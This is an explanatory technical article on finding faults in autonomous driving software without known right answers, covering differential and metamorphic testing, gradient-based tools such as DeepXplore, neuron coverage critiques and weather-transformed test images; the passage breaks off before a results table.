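# Generating test inputs that make different autonomous driving systems disagree

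## Driving systems, missing right answers, and two ways to test without them

An autonomous driving system is software that turns sensor data, such as camera images and laser scans, into steering, speed or a planned path. Engineers test it by running it on an input and judging the output. Judging is hard because for most road scenes nobody can say in advance what the right steering angle or path is, and often more than one would be right.

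Testers can work without known right answers in two ways, both older than modern self-driving software. They can run several systems on the same input and look for disagreement, or they can alter an input in a known way and check whether a single system's output responds as a stated rule requires. Competent systems tend to agree on ordinary inputs, so much of the research is about generating inputs that make them disagree.

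### The systems under test

The simplest test subject is a steering network, a neural network that takes an image from a car's front camera and predicts a steering angle. Engineers record video while a human drives, store the human's steering angle with each frame, and train the network to reproduce the angles. ALVINN, a network that predates deep learning, already mapped road images to steering commands. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the later PilotNet as the modern reference point. Steering networks suit software testers because they are small and several are public. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019), for example, uses NVIDIA's DAVE-2 and two networks from a competition run by the online school Udacity. A steering network can't tell from the image alone which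 way to go at a junction, where the same picture can call for a left turn, a right turn or neither, so later designs added a navigation command as a second input.

An end-to-end driving system is a learned system that maps sensor data directly to a path or to controls. The narrowest case is a network that only steers, but the term now usually refers to much larger systems. By Guan and colleagues' definition, such a system may have plenty of internal structure, provided that training shapes all of it towards the final driving action. UniAD, an influential design, has parts that detect objects, track them, map the road and predict traffic, and its designers organised them all around the planned path. Some newer systems also write out a chain of reasoning before they produce a path. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026)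 tested models on rare and awkward road scenes. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2, one of these reasoning systems, planned best, with paths that were on average 2.5 metres from the human expert's, compared with 10.9 metres for UniAD.

Modular stacks split the work among separate programs, each passing its results to the next. Localization works out where the car is, perception finds the objects around it, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake. Baidu's Apollo and Tier IV's Autoware are the two open-source stacks that researchers use most. Jung, Paek and Kong (2025), in *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms*, found the same four modules in both, but with different contents. For example, Autoware works on lane driving and parking in parallel and then activates one of the two, while Apollo first selects a single scenario and computes a path only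 for that. So when Apollo and Autoware disagree on a road scene, the cause may be in any module of either stack. An engineer can look for it by inspecting the modules separately, which is much harder with a single network.

Many drivers have met this kind of software as driver assistance, where a human stays responsible. A well-known open-source example is openpilot, from comma.ai. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, the company has shipped end-to-end models since 2021, with no hand-coded features and no reference to lane lines, and it trained the model in this release entirely inside a learned simulator. How a system is built is a poor guide to how much of the driving it takes over. The end-to-end openpilot assists a driver, whereas Jung and colleagues describe both modular stacks as having Level 4 autonomy, which means the car needs no human standing by within its permitted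 conditions.

### Why the right answer is missing

A test oracle is any means of checking whether a program's output is right. For a program that adds numbers, a calculator will do. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, by Liu, Kuo and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as the situation where no oracle exists or using one takes too many resources. Both difficulties arise in testing driving systems.

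A car coming up behind a slow construction vehicle, with an empty second lane in its direction, can either brake and follow or change lanes and pass. Following calls for a steering angle near zero and passing for a few degrees to one side, and a good driver might do either. A steering angle halfway between the two would be worse than both, since it would take the car along the lane marking. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar choice in a scene from its collection of 4,021 difficult driving clips from the robotaxi company Waymo. Some of the reference paths for the scene keep the lane and others change it. One model's path ran fast between the two and received the lowest score the scale allows.

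If a tester treats the path a human drove as the only right answer, other acceptable paths count as errors. Wagner and colleagues and Waymo's team both criticize the usual distance scores for this. Waymo instead had trained raters choose three different five-second paths per scene and grade each from 0 to 10, deducting two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and one point for needless braking or poor progress. A model gets the grade of whichever path it matches. At ordinary speeds, it gets the full grade if its position three seconds ahead is within one metre sideways and four metres lengthwise of that path, and the score falls beyond those limits. Across 19 entries to Waymo's public challenge, Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between closeness to the recorded path and agreement with the raters. One entry with some of the smallest distance errors scored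 below most others on the raters' scale.

That is a decent oracle, but people have to watch every clip, pick the critical moment and grade the options. That much work is manageable for a fixed collection, but not for a program that produces thousands of new images no rater has seen.

An easier approach is to check only for things that are wrong in any scene. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes an oracle that compares a simulated drive with a list of safety properties and traffic rules and returns a pass or a fail for each. Stocco and colleagues counted only collisions and leaving the road as failures, for reasons that apply to every steering network. The best steering angle for a new scene is generally unknown. Even if testers knew it, they would have no principled way to decide beforehand how large a deviation counts as an error, because a series of slightly poor angles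 may take the car off the road or may have no serious effect. Rules of this kind catch crashes but miss bad driving that doesn't lead to one. They also require a whole drive, and a tester may have only a single image.

### Several systems, one input

Differential testing can find faults when the right answer is unknown. The tester runs comparable systems on the same input and treats a difference in their outputs as a possible fault. McKeeman (1998) introduced the method and its name in *Differential Testing for Software*, while testing compilers for the computer maker DIGITAL. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and it is impractical to work out by hand what a long random program should print. McKeeman's generator wrote random programs in the language C, several compilers translated them, and another program compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from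 the others, a person investigated. The method found problems that few people would have thought to test for, such as a compiler that rejected the legal expression 1==1==1 and another that failed on a number with too many leading zeros.

For two driving systems f₁ and f₂, an input x, a measure of difference d and a tolerance τ, the tester flags x when

d(f₁(x), f₂(x)) > τ

For steering networks, d can be the difference between two angles in degrees. For planned paths, it might be the average distance between matching points. The tolerance matters because two sound systems will rarely give identical numbers. McKeeman's test programs already allowed for this by printing only a few digits of each decimal number, so that harmless rounding differences would not show up as bugs.

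McKeeman also warned that two results can differ and both be correct, since the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. This is a much bigger problem in driving, because the C standard specifies which choices are open, while no comparable document covers the car behind the construction vehicle. If one system follows the vehicle and the other passes it, the tester has found a disagreement but not a fault. Both systems can also make the same mistake, in which case their outputs don't differ and the test flags nothing. A disagreement is therefore best treated as a reason to examine an input, and agreement as weak evidence that the input is harmless.

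### One system, two inputs

Metamorphic testing needs only one system. Segura, Sánchez and colleagues trace it to *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) from the same year as McKeeman's article. The report's starting point was that testers throw away tests that the software passes, although those tests can still help find bugs. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way connections. Confirming that a route is the shortest would mean ruling out all the others. Instead, the tester can check that the distance stays the same when the start and destination are swapped. The tester can also pick any stop along the reported route and check that the shortest distances to it and onward from it add up to the original total. If either check fails, the program has a bug, which the tester can detect without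 knowing the shortest route.

The rule behind such a check is a metamorphic relation. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, write it as an input relation that implies an output relation:

ir(x₁, x₂) → or(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here x₁ is the source input and x₂ is the follow-up input, a transformed version of x₁. The standard example is a program f that should compute the sine function. Since sin(x) = sin(x + 2π), the input relation is x₂ = x₁ + 2π and the output relation is f(x₁) = f(x₂). A tester who cannot work out sin(12) can still check that the program gives the same value for 12 and for 12 + 2π. Passing this check proves little, because a program that returned zero for every input would also pass, as would one that computed the cosine. A relation's usefulness depends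 on which mistakes it rules out, and Chen and colleagues chose theirs with particular bugs in mind.

In a driving test, the source input x₁ could be a clear road. The input relation defines the follow-up input x₂ as the same road with fog added, and the output relation requires the car to drive no faster in x₂ than in x₁. A system that drives at 60 km/h on the clear road and 65 km/h in fog violates the output relation, and the tester can detect this without knowing whether 60 km/h was a sensible speed. A system that drives at 90 km/h in both conditions passes the test, even if that speed is too fast.

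Differential testing gives the same input to several systems, while metamorphic testing gives one system different versions of an input. In their account of earlier work, Stocco and colleagues likewise separate tools that provoke inconsistencies among several driving systems, such as the gradient search in *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), from tools that compare a scene with a transformed copy. The two methods are easy to confuse because both may darken an image or add rain. A differential test gives the darkened image to every system, whereas a metamorphic test checks one system against a rule for how its outputs on the original and darkened images should relate.

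The two methods can also be combined. Yousefizadeh and colleagues point out that differential testing shows that two versions of a system behave differently but not whether the difference matters for safety, so they use metamorphic relations to judge that. A robustness test, which is closely related to a metamorphic test, checks that one model's output stays acceptable when its input changes within a set limit.

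### Recorded data and moving cars

All of these tests can be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the system makes predictions on recorded data. It may output a sharp left turn, but the next frame is still the one the camera recorded. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move the car, nearly always in a simulator, which changes what the cameras pick up next. Open-loop tests are quick and repeatable. Closed-loop tests take hours per model and can vary from run to run, but only they resemble driving.

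*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tested steering networks on the same 50 random scenarios in open loop and closed loop. A network passed open loop if its average error stayed under 2.5 degrees, and passed closed loop if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) found that large open-loop errors always led to serious safety violations once the network was steering, but many violations appeared only in closed loop, where small errors could build up. These errors were measured against a known answer, so the finding applies to disagreements between networks only by analogy. The analogy suggests that a large disagreement on a single image is worth investigating and that a small one proves little.

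End-to-end systems show a similar gap. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop scores, which are computed from recorded data, with scores on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the simulator CARLA. Over seven systems, the distance between predicted and recorded paths had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score. A perfect predictor would have reached −1, and with so few systems −0.36 could easily be chance. UniAD had the smallest distance error of the seven and the second-worst driving score. Newer open-loop scores, which check a predicted path for collisions, road edges and progress, predicted the driving score far better, with an encouraging correlation of 0.90, though over only eight systems.

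Guan and colleagues give a structural reason for the gap. Recorded data contains situations that a competent human driver got into, whereas a self-driving system must handle situations it creates itself, including those that follow from its own mistakes. Some set-ups mix the two settings. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the other vehicles replay their recorded paths while the simulator renders new camera views for the car under test. This keeps the traffic realistic, but the other vehicles don't brake when that car is in the wrong place.

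Closed-loop testing also makes it hard to give two driving systems the same input, because systems that start in the same scene receive different images as soon as their actions differ. Suppose a tester scripts a van to cut in sharply ahead of the car. One system slows early, and the van pulls into a wide gap. Another keeps its speed and gets the near miss the tester wanted. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the term "closed-loop drift" for this problem, in which the tested system's reactions carry the scenario away from the event it was built to produce. The two systems share only the starting situation and the rules that govern the other traffic, so the outputs to compare are whole drives, including whether each one ended in a crash.

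## Gradient search for images that split steering networks

A tester can calculate how each pixel of an image affects the angle a steering network predicts, and then change the pixels so that two networks' angles move apart. Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore on this idea in 2017, and it is the usual point of comparison for later tools of this kind. They tested it on fifteen networks, three of which steer a car. The others classify handwritten digits, photographs, PDF files and Android apps, and several of the experiments that best explain the method used only the digits.

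### How the search works

A neural network passes an image through layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron combines the outputs of earlier neurons, using weights set during training. By applying calculus across all the layers, a program can work out how much a chosen output would rise if any given pixel became slightly brighter. These numbers, one for each pixel, make up the gradient. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, but DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

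Pei and colleagues illustrate the search with two networks that sort pictures into cars and faces. The seed input is a photo of a red car, which both networks label correctly. The search alters the photo so that one network stays confident in "car" while the other's confidence falls, until the other network's answer becomes "face". In general, it runs as follows:

1. Choose a seed input, an unlabelled image that all the networks put in the same class, c.
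2. Pick one of the networks at random.
3. Compute the gradient of an objective that rises when the other networks become more confident in c, when the picked network becomes less confident in c, and when a neuron that no earlier test has activated becomes more active.
4. Adjust the gradient so that the image stays plausible, and change the image by one step in the resulting direction.
5. Run all the networks on the new image. If the picked network now gives a different answer from the others, save the image and go to the next seed. Otherwise, return to step 3.

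The objective is

obj(x) = Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Here x is the current image, and Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to the old answer c. Network j is the one picked at random, and the sum covers all the others. The output of the unused neuron n is fₙ(x). A larger λ₁ gives more weight to lowering network j's confidence in c than to keeping the others' high, while a larger λ₂ gives more weight to activating unused neurons than to finding disagreements.

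The sum over the other networks matters because similar networks react to many changes in similar ways. A search that only lowered one network's confidence might well fool them all, producing no disagreement.

Each step replaces x with x + s · G, where G is the adjusted gradient and s is the step size. If the steps are too large, the search can jump back and forth across the best point, and if they are too small, it takes longer. Step size hardly mattered for the steering networks, where the search found the first disagreement in about half a second at every step size from 0.01 to 100. Because the gradient is only a local guide, the search can fail from one seed even though an image that splits the networks may exist elsewhere.

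### Keeping the images plausible

An unrestricted search would change each pixel separately and produce speckle that no camera records. Pei and colleagues prevent this by editing the gradient before each step, using one of three rules they wrote for images.

The lighting rule changes every pixel by the same amount, brightening the image if the average of the gradient's entries is positive and darkening it if the average is negative. The rectangle rule applies the gradient only inside one small rectangle, which the search can place anywhere. This simulates an object or an attacker blocking part of the lens. The small-patches rule simulates dirt on the lens. It selects many tiny squares and can only darken them, so a square where the average gradient is positive stays unchanged.

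The lighting rule gives the most believable images, although its uniform change leaves out the headlights, glare and longer shadows of real dusk. The rectangle is less natural because each pixel inside it follows its own gradient, which produces a pattern tuned to the networks under test. A leaf or a sticker on the lens would match that pattern only by chance.

### When two angles count as different

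The objective above is for networks that choose among classes, but a steering network outputs a number. The natural adaptation is to replace the probability with the angle, so that the search raises some networks' angles and lowers another's. The stopping test is harder to adapt because classifiers disagree whenever their labels differ, while comparing angles requires a tolerance. Pei and colleagues count differences between steering networks without stating how large a gap has to be. Their opening example is clear-cut, with a network steering left on a recorded frame but right, towards a guard rail, on a slightly darker copy.

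Other studies of steering networks state explicitly what counts as a disagreement. In *Arguing Machines* (2017), two networks steer from the same video, and a human supervisor takes over whenever their outputs differ by more than a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the overall error but makes the supervisor take over more often. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) uses an angle threshold, chosen on expert advice, to classify each angle as "left", "straight" or "right". The class-based objective then applies without changes, but the class boundaries distort the comparison. With a threshold of 5 degrees, angles of 4.9 and 5.1 degrees would count as a disagreement, while 6 and 24 degrees would count as agreement.

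A tolerance also needs a unit. Many steering networks learn from recordings that Udacity released for its competition. According to *DeepTest* (2017), the angles in those recordings run from −25 to +25 degrees, and dividing them by 25 puts the networks' outputs between −1 and 1. A tolerance of 0.3 on that scale is 7.5 degrees.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has only two pixels, a and b, with brightness between 0 and 1, and two very simple steering networks compute

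f₁ = 0.6a − 0.2b and f₂ = 0.1a + 0.3b

The seed is a uniform grey image, a = b = 0.5, for which both networks output 0.20, or 5 degrees on the Udacity scale. The search picks the second network, so it raises f₁ and lowers f₂. With λ₁ = 1 and no coverage term, the objective is f₁ − f₂ = 0.5a − 0.5b. Its gradient is 0.5 for a and −0.5 for b, so with a step size of 0.4, each step brightens a by 0.2 and darkens b by 0.2.

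| | a | b | f₁ | f₂ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| After step 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

With a tolerance of 0.3, the tester records a disagreement after the second step, when the two networks steer at 13 and 3 degrees. In a real network, the gradient changes with the image, so the program must recompute it at every step.

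Under the lighting rule, the same search can't move. The average of 0.5 and −0.5 is zero, so the rule neither brightens nor darkens the image. When both pixels brighten by the same amount, both networks' outputs rise equally. At a = b = 0.9, for instance, both output 0.36, or 9 degrees. If the right angle for the scene is still 5 degrees, both networks are wrong by 4 degrees but don't disagree.

The small-patches rule gets further but still falls short because it can only darken, which helps with b but not with a. Even when b is completely black, the outputs are 0.30 and 0.05, a gap of 0.25, so the tester would report a disagreement at a tolerance of 0.2 but not at 0.3. The number of disagreements such a study finds therefore depends on the permitted changes and the tolerance as well as on the networks.

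### What the search found in steering networks

Pei and colleagues compared three variants of NVIDIA's DAVE-2, all trained on the same 101,396 frames from the Udacity recordings. One variant reproduced the original design. Another, DAVE-norminit, removed a normalization layer and scaled the random starting weights differently. The third, DAVE-dropout, had fewer layers and added dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training. The search started from 2,000 randomly chosen test frames and used only the lighting rule. It found 1,720 differences for the original design, 1,866 for DAVE-norminit and 1,930 for DAVE-dropout.

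Those are high numbers for three closely related networks trained on the same data. They suggest that networks which all reproduce the human driver's angles can still respond quite differently once the brightness changes. They don't count driving faults, though, and without a stated tolerance nobody can tell how many of the differences would matter on a road. The tests were also open-loop, on single recorded frames, so when Pei and colleagues describe cars crashing into guard rails, they are inferring each crash from one predicted angle. The accuracies they give for the three networks, all above 99.9%, are one minus the mean squared error of the angle, not the share of frames with a correct answer.

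A further doubt comes from *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2020), which ran the released DeepXplore code, unchanged, on the same three kinds of network. With the lighting rule, the search succeeded in 37% of cases on average. Pei and colleagues' counts, also from lighting changes alone, amount to between 86% and 97% of the number of seeds. A different tolerance, step limit or way of counting could each explain the gap, but neither paper gives enough detail to decide.

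In the rerun, the rectangle rule succeeded in 93% of cases and the small patches in only 7%. The rectangle rule probably did better partly because the search can set each pixel inside the rectangle separately, whereas the lighting rule lets it adjust only a single number. If so, the rule with the highest success rate also produces some of the least natural images.

### Networks that are almost the same

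The search slows down sharply when it compares two versions of one network, which developers often want to do. To measure this, Pei and colleagues trained LeNet-1, a small classifier of handwritten digits, and variants that differed from it by a controlled amount. They counted the steps to the first disagreement, averaged over 100 seeds, and stopped each search after 1,000 steps.

| Difference between the two networks | Average steps to a disagreement |
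|---|---|
| 1 training image | none within 1,000 |
| 100 training images | 616 |
| 10,000 training images | 257 |
| 5 rounds of training | 454 |
| 40 rounds of training | 210 |
| 1 filter per convolutional layer | 70 |
| 4 filters per convolutional layer | 19 |

The type of difference between the networks mattered as much as its size. The search split networks that differed by one filter, a small design change, far more quickly than networks that differed by 10,000 training images.

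Much of the slowdown comes from the objective. With two networks and λ₁ = 1, its first two terms are one network's confidence minus the other's. If the networks are nearly identical, these terms almost cancel everywhere, so the gradient gives little indication of how to change the image. This is a problem for driving companies, because a minor software update produces two nearly identical networks.

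The generated images can also be used to retrain networks and find mislabelled training data. Pei and colleagues added 100 generated images to the training data of three digit classifiers, labelling them by majority vote among the networks. Accuracy improved by 1–3% more than it did with random images or adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. In another experiment, they relabelled 30% of the nines in a training set as ones and trained a second network on the damaged data. They then generated images that the clean network classified as nines and the damaged one as ones, and looked for the training images that most resembled them. This identified 95.6% of the false labels. They did not report repeating either experiment with driving networks.

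### Neuron coverage and its critics

The last term of the objective uses neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests executes. Code coverage is almost useless for testing a neural network because nearly any image executes all the code. In the study, ten random images executed every line for all the networks, but the same number of images activated only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons in the steering networks.

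Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input. For a set of inputs T and a set of neurons N,

NCov(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

The formula that Pei and colleagues printed has "for all x" where this one has "for at least one x". That must be a slip, because their text counts a neuron as covered when at least one input activates it. Suppose a network has four neurons, one image activates the first two, and another activates the second and third. Coverage is 3/4 by the text and 1/4 by the printed formula, under which adding tests could never raise coverage and would often lower it. *TensorFuzz* (2018), a tool for the random testing of neural networks, gives the definition correctly. The slip reappears in the most extensive critique of the measure, by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron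 Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*

With equal numbers of images, DeepXplore's images covered on average 34.4% more neurons than random test images and 33.2% more than adversarial examples. This is not surprising, because coverage was part of DeepXplore's objective but not the adversarial method's. The result shows that the search can raise coverage, but not whether higher coverage makes tests better.

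Pei and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that it does. First, different digits activate different neurons. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, about 84 of which were active at a time, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 46. Second, they ran the search on digits with and without the coverage term. In three trials, the term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and their measure of diversity by 7% to 30%, but reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They considered this worthwhile because many disagreements may have the same cause.

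The diversity measure is weak, however, because it averages the generated images' distance from their seed, not from one another. This experiment allowed only lighting changes, so a greater distance mostly means that the search brightened or darkened the picture more. Full coverage is also too easy to reach to be much help in deciding when a network has been tested enough. For the steering networks, DeepXplore reached it from twelve seed images in about ten seconds, excluding the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate.

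*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage more likely come from the adversarial search that accompanies it. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage goes with more successful attacks. To two standard adversarial attacks, they added a term that spreads activity over more neurons, and they generated 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images. They used eight networks, including two DAVE-2 variants, and their datasets included Udacity's. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the attacks' success, and 33 showed a negative one. In 44 of the 64 results, images tended to become less natural as coverage rose.

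This study counts a defect when an attack fools a single network, so it doesn't directly measure whether coverage helps to make two networks disagree. But the drop in disagreements in Pei and colleagues' own trials is consistent with its findings. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't call it useless.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, partly supports coverage-driven methods. It confirms that gradient attacks expose more defects than these methods do, but retraining on the attack images did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had found. The two approaches may therefore find different faults, which would be a reason to keep both.

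Others accepted the criticism and looked for a better measure. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposes "neural coverage", which drops the original measure's crude threshold and measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary, and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that this creates problems the original measure doesn't have. If two tests drive a neuron's output to +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger test suite can't be worse. The 2021 paper proposes updating the value only when it rises, but then the result varies with the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Neural coverage also has no maximum, so a tester can't express it as a percentage or use it to decide when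 to stop testing.

Researchers still study neuron coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists many criteria that followed DeepXplore, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to language models. The case for using the coverage term to split two steering networks is weak, because the evidence for it comes from digit images and it is mainly the disagreement terms that push the networks' outputs apart.

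### One network, no gradients, or a compressed copy

DeepXplore needs at least two networks for the same task and full access to the weights of each. Later tools remove one requirement or the other.

In *DLFuzz*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018) tested a single network instead of comparing two. Their tool still follows gradients and rewards neuron coverage, but it compares the network's answers before and after a change to the image too small to see. If the label changes, one of the two answers must be wrong. They call this differential testing, but it is a robustness test because it involves only one model, so it can't show where two driving systems disagree.

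On digits and photographs, Guo and colleagues' tool, DLFuzz, generated over four times as many adversarial inputs as DeepXplore, with changes about 90% smaller. They checked all 366 of their images by eye and found none that now showed something else. The comparison of quantities favors DLFuzz because it can keep several images per seed, while DeepXplore goes on to the next seed after one success. On one digit classifier, DeepXplore produced 20 images from 20 seeds, the most it could in a single pass, and DLFuzz produced 47.

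Matos Júnior and colleagues kept the two networks and gave up the gradient. Their tool, DAEGEN, changes one random pixel to a random value, runs both networks, and keeps the change if a score improves. The score is

|f₁(x′) − f₂(x′)| − c · ‖x′ − x‖

where x is the seed, x′ is the altered image and c sets the penalty for moving away from the seed. This needs only the networks' outputs, so it would work on a competitor's closed software. On the three DAVE-2 variants it succeeded every time, in about five seconds on average, and its images were much closer to their seeds than DeepXplore's.

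Distance from the seed image is a poor guide to realism in driving. Slightly darkening an image changes every pixel and so produces a large distance, even though any camera might record such an image at dusk. DAEGEN's scattered wrong pixels produce a small distance but don't resemble anything seen on a road. The unit of the steering angle also matters. In Matos Júnior and colleagues' example, both networks first output 0.19, which the text gives in degrees, and the altered image makes their outputs differ by 0.21. No driver would notice a gap of 0.21 degrees, but 0.21 radians is 12 degrees, which could take the car off the road.

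*DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) addresses the hardest case for DeepXplore, two nearly identical networks. Developers often shrink a trained network to fit on a small device, for example by storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32, which is known as quantization. The smaller copy should behave like the original. Because shrinking shifts the network's decision boundaries only slightly, the inputs on which the two disagree nearly always lie close to a boundary, where the network's two best answers are almost tied.

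DiffChaser therefore searches for near-ties instead of differences. It starts with 1,000 noisy versions of a seed image and scores half on the original network and half on the copy, favoring images with a smaller gap between the network's two highest class scores. It then mixes the pixels of the best-scoring images, changes some at random and repeats until an image falls between the two networks' decision boundaries.

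Xie and colleagues gave each tool two minutes on each of 100 seeds. DiffChaser found disagreements for 82% to 100% of the seeds, depending on the network and on how many of its weights had lost precision. DeepXplore found them for 0% to 21%. The tests used digits and small photographs, and DiffChaser could add noise to any pixel, so the results are little evidence about natural-looking road images. They do show that a search can find inputs on which very similar networks disagree. DiffChaser even found disagreements between networks and their phone-format versions, which Apple's and Google's conversion tools had produced without any intended loss of precision. With Apple's tool, it did so for at least 85% of the seeds.

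*Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) points out that DiffChaser's score is computed from one network at a time, ignoring the difference between the two, and that DiffChaser has to run the networks thousands of times to find one disagreement. Steering poses a more basic obstacle, because a network that outputs an angle has no best and second-best classes that could tie. A tester could first convert the angles into left, straight and right, but would then mostly find images near the conversion thresholds, where a disagreement matters least.

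Two later tools also search without gradients. *DiverGet* (2022), which likewise tests quantized networks, found more disagreements than DiffChaser, but the faster tool to find a first disagreement varied by network. *DiffGAN* (2024) addresses the realism problem by combining an evolutionary search with a generative network, which is trained to produce realistic images. The disagreements it finds can also help train a selector that decides which of several models to trust for each image.

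### Newer driving systems

In these studies, the gradient results for driving come from DAVE-2 variants, not from the end-to-end driving systems of 2025 and 2026. In principle the method would also work on a system like UniAD, because training UniAD from sensor data to planned path already requires gradients through its parts. The tester would measure disagreement by the distance between planned paths instead of the difference between steering angles.

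The plausibility rules would need more work. Such systems use several cameras and a sequence of frames, so a speck of dirt has to stay in the same place on the same lens from one frame to the next, and a change in the light has to affect all the cameras consistently. A company can also compute gradients for its own systems but rarely has a competitor's weights. Modular stacks such as Apollo and Autoware also contain ordinary program code, such as if-then rules that select a driving scenario, and gradients can't usefully pass through those rules. A tester comparing these systems has to work with their outputs alone.

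## Transforming sensor data and comparing how models respond

A tester who sees only a system's outputs can change its inputs in ways a driver would recognize, such as adding fog to a recording of a road. The tester doesn't need gradients, but must choose a transformation, an output relation and a tolerance that are compatible. For example, a rule that steering should stay the same is reasonable for light fog, but not for fog that hides the road.

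### Choosing the rule and the tolerance

*DeepTest*, an early tool of this kind for driving, altered frames from the Udacity recordings. It changed their brightness or contrast, shifted, enlarged, sheared, rotated or blurred them, and added fog or rain with Photoshop filters. The simple changes came in several strengths, such as rotations from 3 to 30 degrees. The strictest relation would require the same angle before and after, but a car can tolerate small differences, so this would flag many harmless ones. The tool instead accepts an altered frame i if

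(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human driver's angle for the original frame, θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the altered one, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered frames. The tester chooses λ, and a larger value permits larger errors.

One of the tested networks, Chauffeur, had an MSE of 0.06 on the scale from −1 to 1. With λ = 5, the rule allows it a squared error of up to 0.30, which is an angle error of 0.55, or nearly 14 degrees. The same rule allows 12.5 degrees for Rambo, which was more accurate on the original frames, and almost 18 degrees for Epoch, which was less accurate. This is reasonable for judging a network against its own record, but it is a poor basis for comparing networks because the least accurate one is allowed the largest error.

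The rule also measures error from the human driver's steering angle rather than from the network's own earlier output, so it isn't quite a metamorphic relation. If Chauffeur steers 13 degrees to the left of the human's angle on the clear frame and 13 degrees to the right of it in fog, it passes even though its output has changed by 26 degrees. The rule also only works on footage with recorded steering.

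Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, compared the two outputs directly:

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ ε

They tried the same values of ε, from 10 to 40 degrees, for every network. This version needs no human labels and would catch the 26-degree swing at a tolerance of 10 or 20 degrees, but it misses a network that makes the same mistake on both images.

### Fog, rain and snow on recorded footage

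Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch came second, third and sixth in Udacity's competition. For the simple changes, *DeepTest* describes making 70 altered copies of each of 1,000 test frames. A further search stacked several changes on one image and kept the combinations that raised neuron coverage. With λ = 5, the tool reported 6,339 errors:

| Change to the image | Rambo | Chauffeur | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
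| Simple changes | 49 | 152 | 129 |
| Rain | 27 | 650 | 64 |
| Fog | 4,112 | 201 | 135 |
| Stacked changes | 666 | 89 | 65 |

(The paper's text swaps the totals for rain and fog. The numbers here follow its tables.)

Raising the tolerance λ from 1 to 10 cut the rain errors from 6,133 to 63, but the fog errors only from 9,018 to 2,801, so many of the fog errors were large. The tool's developers reviewed the 6,339 reports and judged 130 to be false alarms. They also retrained Epoch on some of the foggy and rainy images. Its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on unseen foggy images and from 0.13 to 0.07 on unseen rainy ones, and it did no worse on the original frames.

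Zhang and colleagues objected that the images were unrealistic. The fog looked like a dimmed photo mixed with smoke, and the rain was a set of lines drawn over a sharp picture, although pictures from a wet camera are usually blurred. When a network fails on such an image, the tester can't tell whether the network or the image caused the failure.

Their alternative was a generative adversarial network, which trains one network to produce images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. They used sunny Udacity frames and, from YouTube videos, 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain. The method doesn't need pictures of the same road in different weather. For each kind of weather, an encoder compresses an image into a code that should describe the scene but not the weather, and a generator turns the code back into an image. To add snow, the program encodes a sunny frame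 and passes the code to the snow generator.

The source footage was two sunny recordings totaling 20,826 frames. The table shows the number of frames on which each network broke the relation at the strictest and loosest tolerances.

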